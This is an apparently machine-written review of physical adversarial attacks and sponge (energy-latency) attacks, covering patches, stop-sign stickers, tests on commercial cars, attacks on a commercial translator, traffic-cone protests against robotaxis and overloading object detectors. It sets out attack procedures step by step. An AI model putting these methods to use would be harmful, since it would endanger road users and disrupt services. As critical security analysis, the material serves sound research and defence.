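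Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, built patches of this kind for deep networks, with no limit on how far any value inside the patch could move. Training goes as follows:

1. Pick a photograph at random.
2. Rotate and resize the patch at random, and paste it at a random place in the photograph.
3. Compute how each value in the patch affects the probability of the target label.
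4. Adjust the patch to raise that probability, and return to step 1.

Brown and colleagues used EOT to make a patch, varying the photograph and the patch's location as well. The patch therefore doesn't depend on the scene, so one person can compute it and publish it for others to print. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that classifiers trained to give one label to a scene with several objects learn to pick out the most prominent one, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, worked much less well.

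Each patch size was tested on 400 photographs. A patch had to be much larger to reliably fool an unfamiliar classifier, in any scene and at any position, than to fool a known classifier on a single photograph. The printed patch sometimes fooled a phone app it was not designed for, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture. The printable version works best within 20 degrees of upright.

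Brown and colleagues disguised the patch as a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. They argue that attackers may not even need a disguise, because many models run without anyone checking each input, and people who notice the patch may take it for art. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) similarly calls the patch "arguably inconspicuous", although it doesn't look like any real object. Borji (2022) argues in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that an attacker can wait until nobody is watching, and that having a person check every face would defeat the purpose of an automated face verification system. This is convincing for a picture submitted once to a server, but less so for a street sign, which passers-by can report.

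### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti, which passers-by see on road signs and ignore, so that the alteration would "hide in the human psyche". In the terms used here, the stickers are inconspicuous but not imperceptible.

Their method, RP₂, averages over real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles and over simulated changes. It first computes a change over the whole sign, with a penalty that leaves most of the surface untouched. The stickers go where changes remain, because the classifier is most vulnerable there. RP₂ then computes the stickers' colours, penalising those that a printer cannot reproduce.

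Eykholt and colleagues tried to make classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They tested two classifiers, one for American signs and one trained mainly on German signs. They photographed the signs from 15 positions up to 40 feet away and filmed some of them from a car moving at up to 20 mph.

| Alteration | Classifier | Success, fixed positions | Success, from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
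| Faint pattern on a poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti words | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The faint poster did at least as well as the more visible stickers because it could change the whole face of the sign. But to use it, an attacker would have to cover or replace the sign, which is harder to do unnoticed than putting up a few stickers. The graffiti words failed at five of the 15 positions. All five were within 10 feet of the sign, and at four of them the classifier correctly reported a stop sign.

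The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) overstates the experimental results when it claims that these stickers can confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves, designed the stickers with full knowledge of how the classifiers worked, and cropped every photograph by hand to show only the sign. When they cropped the pictures of the abstract stickers partly at random, the success rate fell from 100% to about 70% on the American classifier and from 80% to about 60% on the German one.

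A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the scene as well as identify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in its title. Eykholt's group answered with a version of RP₂ that did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts this dispute, also objects that anyone who inspects an altered object can see the changes, and proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs. These results don't show how commercial cars in general would respond.

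### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They do not identify the four, which are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers chose hiding attacks, which use stickers to make a system miss a real sign. They rebuilt the three published methods that had already worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests: the detector version of RP₂ and the later SIB and FTE. They used two surrogate models for each method, giving 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

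They drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Only two combinations worked. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models in the original papers.

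| Attack | Success in its own paper, unfamiliar model | Successful car combinations |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

This may be partly because the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. An appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that does not exist, has to work only once.

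If the car has m separate chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds with probability f at each, then

hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ, and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%. Earlier papers mostly reported an average over distances, which conceals this difference. Wang and colleagues measured RP₂ against a detector it had full access to. RP₂ hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but they estimated 6.6% for a car with a memory. For SIB, the same correction lowered success from 87.1% to 45.1%.

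Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. One of the four cars did not remember signs, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car that the stickers fooled did remember them. A more likely cause of the failures on the car without memory is that its software differs too much from the surrogates.

The slow driving may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres of the test at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If a car has one chance a second to memorise a sign, an attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would succeed in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which is doubtful because all three runs of every combination gave the same result. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least a third of the sign-recognition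 systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

Memory makes small, discreet stickers less attractive to an attacker, because a hiding attack has to work from both far away and close up, and covering a wider range of views generally takes a larger change. A fake sign needs to work only briefly. Wang and colleagues estimate that SIB's fake stop sign would succeed 64.2% of the time against unfamiliar detectors with a memory, although they did not try it on the cars. But all four cars also recognised the ordinary signs that the researchers had put up on the roof for comparison. An attacker who wants a car to report a stop sign that should not be there can therefore put up a normal one, and needs an adversarial pattern only if people must not recognise it as a stop sign.

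### Making a patch hard to see

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tried to keep the strength of a patch without its obvious appearance. IAP alters one square of a particular photograph, and the attacker needs full access to the classifier. To decide where the square goes, it scores each pixel in two ways. One score, J, estimates how much the classifier's answer depends on that part of the image. The other, σ, measures how much the colours vary around the pixel. IAP chooses the square with the largest total of

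J × (σ + a small constant).

A high J means a given change affects the label more, as a larger weight does in the linear example. A high σ means busy texture, such as fur or leaves, where people are less likely to notice a change. Because σ uses the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation, a single straight edge against a plain background does not count as texture.

IAP starts from the original pixels in the square and adjusts them until the classifier gives the target label with 90% confidence. It sets no fixed limit on the size of a change, but penalises changes in smooth areas more than in textured ones. It also scales the red, green and blue values of a pixel together, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue.

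Dutta and Zhang compared IAP with earlier patches on 1,000 photographs, with "toaster" as the target label. Every patch covered 14% of the image. These are the results for ResNet-50, with LPIPS measured inside the patch only:

| Patch | How it changes the square | Success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | Replaces it with a pattern for any scene | 99.1% | 0.74 |
| LaVAN | Replaces it with a pattern for this image | 100% | 0.78 |
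| GDPA | Blends a generated pattern into it | 93.7% | 0.57 |
| MPGD | Runs PGD inside it, with ε = 16/255 | 97.8% | 0.24 |
| IAP | Changes texture and keeps the hue | 99.5% | 0.12 |

They also showed pairs of original and altered photographs side by side to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the altered image in 94.5% of the MPGD pairs and 4.2% of the IAP pairs. MPGD changed no pixel value by more than 16/255, while IAP had no such limit, so the pixel budget was again a poor predictor of what people notice. Participants could also answer that both images looked clean, so a test that made them choose one would better show whether they could tell the images apart.

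For IAP, a larger patch is both more effective and harder to see, because the changes spread over a wider area. In a separate test on another classifier, Dutta and Zhang report success rates of 72.2% for a patch covering 2% of the image, at least 90.7% for patches covering 4% or more, and 99.4% at 14%. At a fixed size, there is the usual trade-off between effectiveness and imperceptibility. Penalising visible changes more heavily lowers success slightly, while using a standard optimiser that ignores hue raises it slightly but makes the patch much easier to see.

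The invisibility applies only to image files. For a printed test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker instead of the original pixels and counted any wrong label as a success. The printed patch fooled the classifier in 70% of photographs, which showed five objects from five viewpoints each. A person would see a sticker, so the experiment does not show that a printed patch can be both effective and imperceptible.

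### What patch detectors catch

A system's owner can use software to check every image for patches, which would be tedious and expensive for people to do. Many patch defences look for a compact area that strongly influences the classifier or has unusual texture, then erase or repaint it. Dutta and Zhang tested the five patches against six such defences. The table gives the share of images that ResNet-50 still labelled "toaster" afterwards.

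| Defence | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | GDPA | MPGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| DW | 1.4% | 54.0% | 1.3% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 52.1% | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 57.0% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 67.1% | 68.2% | 78.6% |

An attack that is visible to people is not necessarily visible to software. Brown and colleagues' conspicuous patch would succeed against an unprotected system with nobody watching, but Jujutsu stopped it every time. People spotted MPGD in nearly every pair, yet it got past five of the six defences more than two-thirds of the time, and only SAC usually stopped it. An attacker therefore has to know whether people or software will be checking for the attack.

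This also gives an attacker a reason to use a faint patch even when no person will look at it. IAP performs only slightly better than Brown and colleagues' patch on an undefended ResNet-50 (99.5% versus 99.1%), but far better against the SAC defence (100% versus 2.7%). However, the designers of these defences built them around earlier, more visible patches, and a detector trained on IAP images might do better.

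## Sponge inputs: when the aim is only to stop a service

Unlike the integrity attacks described so far, a sponge input is used to attack availability. The attacker designs it to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in *Sponge Examples* (2020). To their knowledge, it was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system.

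They kept the size of the input fixed, so the attacker could not simply send a longer text or a bigger picture. Two inputs of the same size can still require very different amounts of work, because engineers speed up neural networks with shortcuts that help on typical inputs and may fail on odd ones. If C(x) is the time or energy that the model spends on an input x, the attacker's problem is to

maximise C(x) over all inputs x of a given size.

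Unlike the standard problem, a sponge attack has no original image and no budget ε, so the input can look like anything.

There is also no wrong label to count, so researchers need other measures of success. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists several. One is the share of altered inputs that take longer than their originals, which counts a 1% delay the same as a 1,000% delay. The average relative increase in time or energy is more informative.

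### Text that takes more steps

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed dictionary of words and word fragments. A familiar word often takes one token, while an unfamiliar one breaks into several. Shumailov and colleagues give three strings of equal length:

| Text | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Athazagoraphobia | 16 | 4 |
| Athazagoraphpbia (one typing error) | 16 | 7 |
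| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | 16 | 16 |

A translation model writes its output one token at a time until it produces an end-of-sentence marker. Each step depends on all the input tokens and all the output so far, so the work grows roughly with the number of input tokens times the number of output tokens. If an input has four times as many tokens as usual and its translation is also four times as long, the model does about 16 times the work.

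To find such inputs, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by selection:

1. Start with a pool of random texts.
2. Measure the time or energy that the model spends on each.
3. Keep the costliest 10% as parents.
4. Join the left part of one parent to the right part of another, and change some words at random.
5. Return to step 2 with the new texts.

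This method needs no gradient, so an attacker without access to the model can run it by timing the replies. An attacker with access can instead estimate the number of operations, which is less noisy. The table gives results for attackers with access, measured on a GPU. Each figure is a multiple of the value for ordinary text of the same length.

| Task | Input length | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
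|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German, 2016 task | 15 | 1.6 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| English to German, 2018 task | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

*Sponge Examples* reports in its text maximum increases of 26 times for energy and 30 times for delay, though it seems to swap the two figures. A separate run on one of the German translators reached about 41 times the energy and 43 times the delay.

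Shumailov and colleagues also sent sponge inputs made on one translator to three others, without using measurements from the new targets to tune the inputs. Energy use rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 for random text on the same three translation tasks. The two experiments had different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker who cannot time the target's replies may do about as well with random text, which takes no skill to produce.

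### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues then attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, knowing nothing about its internals. Each input had 50 characters, although the service accepted up to 10,000. They sent one request at a time, timed the replies and ran the genetic algorithm four times from scratch, with a pool of 500 texts and 50 rounds each time. All four runs found inputs that took far longer than ordinary text. Ordinary text averaged 1 millisecond, while the slowest sponge inputs took about 6 seconds.

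The factor of 6,000 compares the slowest sponge input with the average ordinary one, so a typical sponge input caused a smaller delay. Results also varied widely within the pool. Shumailov and colleagues suspect that Azure was storing its answers, so that a text that had slowed it once got an almost instant answer the next time and the search had to find new ones. They could not measure Azure's energy use. They suggest that it also rose by a factor of thousands, but they extrapolate this from results on their own hardware.

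Later accounts of the test differ. A web copy of *Sponge Examples* misprints the times as 111 milliseconds and 666 seconds, which keeps the ratio but turns a wait of several seconds into one of 11 minutes. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) gets the times about right ("several seconds") but describes sponge examples in general as inputs that increase the resources a model uses without changing its answer. The search on Azure rewarded only delay. This attack, the best-known sponge attack, was conspicuous in both its input and its output. Some translations of a 50-character input ran to thousands of characters, which anyone reading them would have noticed.

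### Images that leave less to skip

Most image classifiers resize every picture to the same dimensions, so an attacker cannot make the model process more pixels by sending a larger picture. The attacker can instead target a shortcut that some chips use. After most layers, a typical network applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so these chips skip those multiplications and avoid fetching the zeros from memory. The higher the activation density, which is the share of values that are not zero, the less the chip can skip.

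An attacker with access to the model can use gradients to raise the share of activations that are non-zero. Counting non-zero values gives no useful gradient, so Shumailov and colleagues maximised the overall size of the activations in all layers. On a simulated chip that skips zeros, processing their images took only 1% to 3% more energy than processing ordinary photographs. On real graphics chips, the difference was too small to observe reliably.

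Even a perfect attack of this kind could only cancel the chip's energy savings. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the simulated chip used between 71% and 87% as much energy on ordinary photographs as a chip without the shortcut, depending on the classifier. Cancelling all the savings would therefore raise energy use by between 15% and 41%. An attack on a language model can raise it further, because the model's output can continue for as long as the software allows.

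Other shortcuts in image models have the same weakness and usually the same kind of limit. For example, some networks have early exits, where the model stops as soon as an intermediate layer gives an answer with high confidence. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe an attack called DeepSloth that makes those intermediate answers uncertain, within an ordinary pixel budget, so that the picture has to go through the whole network. At worst, the owner has to run the full network on every picture.

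### Plain pictures work about as well

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that optimised sponge images tend to have flat, evenly coloured surfaces, and worked out why. A network's first filters respond to patterns such as edges. On a flat surface they find almost nothing, so their outputs all lie close to zero. The next step, batch normalisation, turns each output x into

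γ(x − μ)/s + β,

where γ, μ, s and β are fixed after training. When γ is positive, the result is above zero, and so survives ReLU, if x is larger than

θ = μ − βs/γ.

In common classifiers, this threshold is more often negative than positive, so outputs clustered around zero tend to lie above it and few become zeros. A busy picture produces outputs spread far to both sides of zero, and ReLU sets many of the negative ones to zero.

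If flatness is what matters, the attacker can skip the optimisation. Müller and Quiring drew every pixel at random from a narrow range around one brightness, with a standard deviation of 2/255. The result is a nearly plain rectangle, mostly black or dark grey. They compared it with their own versions of the two earlier methods, the genetic algorithm and the gradient method, and with the 100 densest photographs out of 50,000 ordinary ones. These are the activation densities, with the better of the two optimised methods in each row:

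| Classifier | Average photograph | Optimised sponge | Nearly plain image | 100 densest photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.555 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.551 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.462 | 0.437 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.513 |
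| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.684 | 0.669 |

The plain images were more effective than the optimised ones on three of the seven classifiers and nearly as effective on three others. An optimised image took between 23 and 136 minutes to make, depending on the method and the classifier, while a plain one took negligible time. Optimisation therefore gave the attacker no clear gain in effect, and it did not disguise the images, since both kinds look artificial.

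An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can use the ordinary photographs in the last column. These also show plain surfaces but are unaltered, and Müller and Quiring call them inconspicuous. Each took at most 8 seconds to find. Their increase in density over the average photograph was 60% to 76% of the plain images' increase, so the attacker gives up roughly a third of the effect.

Müller and Quiring measured density but not energy or delay. In the earlier experiments on ResNet-18, an increase of 0.089 in density went with about 3% more energy. At the same rate, the plain images' increase of 0.118 would mean about 4% more energy, which would hardly slow a service and would not stop it.

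### The argument that visibility does not matter

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write that an attacker may not need imperceptible inputs when the goal is an immediate denial of service, but that stealth is crucial in other cases. Spelled out, the argument for the first half of that claim has four premises:

1. The failure announces itself, whatever the input looks like.
2. No person inspects the input before the model processes it.
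3. The harm is done before anyone reacts.
4. Nobody catches the attacker, or the attacker does not care.

Users can plainly see that something is wrong when a translator takes six seconds over a short phrase, so the first premise holds for an outage. But they can't see the cause. Engineers have to find out whether a machine has broken down, traffic has surged or somebody is attacking, and a log full of strings like "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" would help them a great deal. They would have to search for longer if the inputs looked like ordinary sentences. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe a method by Boucher and colleagues for making such inputs. It inserts invisible characters and swaps letters for look-alikes, which increases the computation a language model has to do.

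Software can inspect every request to a busy online service, which people cannot do. Counting the tokens in a text takes almost no time compared with translating it, and a text with one token per character is easy to flag. Müller and Quiring added slight noise to their plain pictures partly because a service can easily detect the same image sent repeatedly.

Whether a sponge attack does harm before the operator can react depends on the target. A machine that must respond within a fraction of a second can fail because of one slow answer. A public translation service recovers once the sponge inputs stop, so the attacker has to keep sending them, and the operator can block the account in the meantime.

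How an input looks has little effect on whether the attacker is caught. Shumailov and colleagues sent about 200,000 queries to Azure from a paid account, and Microsoft could presumably have traced them to that account even if every text had looked natural. An attacker can more easily deny malicious intent when the input looks natural, but nonsense also leaves some room for denial because typing errors and corrupted files can produce it too.

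### Short outages and long drains

All four premises are about speed, and an attack can also do its damage slowly. As a simple model, let s be the share of the service that users lose while the attack runs, and T the time until somebody removes it. The loss is then

s × T, in hours of full service.

A total outage that engineers end after 2 hours removes 1 × 2 = 2 service-hours. A hidden attack that cuts service by 10% for 30 days (720 hours) removes 0.1 × 720 = 72 service-hours, or 36 times as many. Its total loss exceeds the outage's after 20 hours.

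Visibility enters through T. Suppose an attacker can hide the input at the price of a weaker effect. The figures below are invented for illustration:

| Attack | Input | Share lost | Time to removal | Service-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Conspicuous | 100% | 2 hours | 2 |
| Outage | Hidden | 50% | 3 hours | 1.5 |
| Drain | Conspicuous | 15% | 1 day | 3.6 |
| Drain | Hidden | 10% | 30 days | 72 |

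In the outage, complaints prompt an immediate search for the cause, so hiding the input adds only an hour, and the attacker does better with the strong, conspicuous version. In the drain, nobody complains, and an engineer happening to see a strange input may be the only thing that ends the attack early. Hiding the input then multiplies T by 30, which far outweighs the lost strength. The claim that visibility is tolerable in a denial of service therefore holds only for short outages.

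The model treats every lost hour as equally bad, which is often untrue. An owner with 20% spare capacity could absorb a 10% loss without users noticing, and would lose only money. Two hours without service during an election or an exam could matter more than a month of slight delays. An attacker can also cause a new outage as soon as engineers end the last one, but it would take 36 such outages to match the drain, and the engineers would know what to look for after the first few.

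Sponge text can multiply the resources a request uses by tens or thousands, which suits an attacker who wants an outage. Sponge images add only a few percent, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that the effect of such attacks becomes substantial only over long periods. At 3% extra energy, an image attack takes about 67 hours to waste as much energy as the device normally uses in two hours. The plain dark rectangles are therefore a poor choice for a sustained attack, the only kind they could serve, because they need weeks to have much effect and would stand out to anyone who looked through the images. The dense ordinary photographs suit a patient attacker better, despite their smaller effect.

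Brachemi Meftah and colleagues report a similar choice in EREBA, an attack on networks that switch off layers they do not need. One version keeps each change to an input imperceptible. The other drops that constraint and applies the same change to every input, which makes the worst-case energy use easier to reach but the attack much less stealthy.

### Drains through the model or the sensor

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced sponge poisoning, an attack that needs no strange inputs. The attacker interferes with the model's training so that the model produces fewer zero activations on every later input. Controlling a few of the training updates is enough, and an attacker could do this when, for instance, the owner pays an outside company to train the model. The attack can cancel nearly all the savings from specialised hardware. Inspecting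 the inputs won't reveal it, because the attacker hasn't changed them. The paper also found that cleaning a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford, which makes T longer still.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos studied an attack that slowly drains energy from devices running spiking neural networks. Neurons in these networks send brief pulses, or spikes, and otherwise stay silent. On chips designed for them, energy use is roughly proportional to the number of operations the spikes trigger, so the networks suit battery-powered devices that are always on. The input is a stream of events from a special camera or microphone, and each event is either present or absent. The attacker adds and removes events to make the neurons fire more.

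Raptis and Stratigopoulos, with full access to the network, first computed a separate change for each input, adding a term to the optimisation to preserve the original answer. This took from about one second to four minutes per input on a powerful graphics chip, far too slow for a live sensor. They then computed a single change for each network, which took about a minute, and applied it to every input. An attacker could install this change by tampering with the sensor's software, or perhaps produce it with a fixed light in the camera's view or a constant sound near the microphone.

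| Task | Accuracy without attack | Operations, separate changes | Accuracy | Operations, reusable change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 1.50× | 97.7% | 1.19× | 90.2% |
| Spoken digits | 76.15% | 1.61× | 76.06% | 1.24× | 65.8% |
| Hand gestures | 86.7% | 2.60× | 85.2% | 1.09× | 81.1% |

The reusable change is practical, but Raptis and Stratigopoulos report that it lowers accuracy by 5.7 to 10.35 percentage points (the smallest loss in their table is 5.6), compared with at most 1.5 points for changes made separately for each input. The objective used to create the reusable change has no term to protect the model's answer, because a change that protects the answer for one input may push the answer for another towards a mistake.

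Losing accuracy makes the attack easier to notice, since the device has to seem to work normally while its battery runs down. For handwritten digits, the error rate rises more than fivefold, from 1.8% to 9.8%, and the network settles on its answer later, by about 14% of the recording. For gestures, the error rate rises from 13.3% to 18.9%, which a user might blame on a mediocre device. People can notice these effects without seeing the altered input, which few would ever look at.

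The attacker's gain is modest. If running the network were the device's only use of energy, the reusable change would shorten battery life by between 8% and 19%. The reduction would be smaller in practice because sensors and radios use energy too. Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by a published figure for Intel's Loihi chip, rather than measuring it on a chip. They estimate that a device recognising one gesture per second would waste about 7 watt-hours a year, roughly half a phone's battery charge. That could matter for a remote sensor with a tiny battery, but would hardly matter for a device that people recharge.

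### Caps on computation

Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the time or energy a model can spend on each input. Before releasing the model, its owner measures how much ordinary inputs take and sets the limit above that. If an input reaches the limit, the system stops processing it and returns an error message. The limit applies equally to a string of slashes and a perfectly disguised sentence, so disguising the input doesn't help the attacker get past it.

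Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and requests take as long as they did in the Azure test. Ten sponge inputs of 6 seconds each keep it busy for a full minute, while ten ordinary requests take a hundredth of a second in total. Limiting the number of requests therefore gives little protection, even at ten a minute per user, as Shumailov and colleagues also observe. If the owner caps each request at 20 milliseconds, 20 times the average, ten sponge inputs take at most a fifth of a second. An attacker would then need 3,000 requests to fill the minute, so a limit on the number of requests becomes effective.

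A tight cap also cuts off some honest users, such as those who send long words, rare languages or tables of codes. In a system that must answer in time, such as a car's vision system, an error message is also a loss of service. Shumailov and colleagues say that designers of these systems have to plan for the slowest possible input and, where necessary, provide a safe fallback.

A cap also does little against drains. The reusable change to spiking networks adds 9% to 24% to the work, so a limit of 20 times the average, or even twice the average, would seldom stop it. Lowering the limit to catch it would also reject many ordinary inputs, because the work they require varies. With a poisoned model, the owner may even set the limit too high, because the ordinary inputs used to choose it already require more work than they should. The owner would have to track average consumption over days and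 compare it with that of a model known to be clean. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also suggest monitoring the pattern of inputs, which again gives the attacker a reason to keep the change small.

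## Stopping a driverless car: traffic cones and overloaded detectors

In July 2023, protesters from Safe Street Rebel, a group that promotes cycling, walking and public transport, stopped driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The taxis belonged to Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. The protesters called their protest the "Week of Cone", according to *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them* (Curry, 2023). *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the protesters also posted a TikTok video to show how it worked.

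A reporter from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, joined the group on the night of 8 July. Four people met at about 9:30 p.m. with bicycles and a supply of cones, and they reached their third and last car at 10:40. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), a disabled car stays where it is until a technician comes to reset it. In a post on 23 July, the group described two Cruise cars that had stalled at opposite ends of a block, with drivers stuck between them.

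*SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), by the local broadcaster KQED, reports that neither company answered when KQED asked why a cone disables the cars. A plausible explanation is that the software detects an object on the bonnet, cannot determine whether it is safe to move, and stops the car. If so, the model has correctly detected an object, and the cone is not an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, though it still causes a denial of service. The companies would find it hard to train this behaviour away, since a car that ignores a cone on its bonnet might ignore a person there.

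The protesters wore masks but didn't want to hide the cones. "We want more discourse about it from everybody," one of them told KSL TV, and the protest drew millions of views online. These protesters needed a conspicuous input, which the sponge attacker in the previous section could merely tolerate. The outage was small. KQED reported that Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at any time and Cruise had 300 at night, so three cars were less than 1% of the total. The California Public Utilities Commission later voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

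### How false boxes load a detector

Researchers have tried to disable a car's vision with patterns that overload its software. Their target is the object detector, which proposes thousands of rectangular boxes for each picture. Each box has a confidence score for containing an object of some class, and several boxes usually land on the same car. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates:

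1. Discard every box with a confidence below a threshold, often 0.25.
2. Sort the remaining boxes, called candidates, by confidence.
3. Keep the top candidate and measure its overlap with each of the others.
4. Delete any candidate of the same class that overlaps it by more than a second threshold, often 0.45.
5. Return to step 3 with the candidates that are left, until there are none.

The measure of overlap is the intersection over union:

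IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one of them).

If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is 80/120 = 0.67 and NMS deletes the less confident one. If the offset is 5 pixels, the IoU is 50/150 = 0.33 and NMS keeps both.

False boxes cause the most work when they are confident enough to pass step 1 and far enough apart to survive step 4. If there are n candidates and none of them overlap, the first round takes n − 1 comparisons, the second n − 2, and so on, which adds up to

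n(n − 1)/2.

Doubling the number of candidates therefore roughly quadruples the work.

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) slowed down YOLO, a popular family of detectors, with a single perturbation that creates false, or "phantom", objects in any picture it is added to. They had first tried the method that Shumailov and colleagues used on image classifiers, which raises the number of non-zero activations, but it failed because most of YOLO's activations are already non-zero.

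Allowing larger pixel changes produced more phantoms but made the attack easier to see, while random noise of the same size did not slow the detector. With Shapira and colleagues' preferred settings, processing took 45% longer and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a video test, the detector's speed fell from about 40 frames a second to about 16. They describe the worst-case running time of NMS as factorial, which would be far worse than quadratic, but the times for each round add rather than multiply.

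### Why 180 million comparisons take so little time

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) describes Groundswell, a later attack of this kind, tested on YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLO, with pictures taken from cars. At its strongest setting, the attack raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. This raised the largest possible number of comparisons roughly 36,000-fold, from 5,050 to about 180 million. But the time per picture rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

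The paper's text claims a more than 300-fold increase in candidates and about 250% more time. But its table gives 188-fold for candidates and 2.7-fold for time, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*.

One reason for the gap is that NMS normally takes little of the total time, 1.7 of the 15.2 milliseconds on unaltered pictures. Nearly all the rest is spent on the neural network, which does the same amount of calculation for every picture of a given size. NMS alone slowed 18-fold, to 30.7 milliseconds.

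That is still far below 36,000-fold, and the graphics chip accounts for most of the difference. If the chip made every possible comparison, each of the 5,050 on an unaltered picture took about 340 nanoseconds on average, and each of the 180 million under attack took about 0.17 nanoseconds. Most of the time on the unaltered picture goes to fixed steps, such as starting the job and moving data, which take as long for ten boxes as for a thousand. The average is much lower under attack because the chip makes many comparisons at once. The true number of comparisons was also probably below the maximum, since some phantoms overlap and NMS deletes them early.

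*Can't Slow me Down*, a paper on defending detectors, models this with a threshold. In *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), the time that NMS takes for n candidates is

T = T₀ if n ≤ N, and T = a × n² if n > N,

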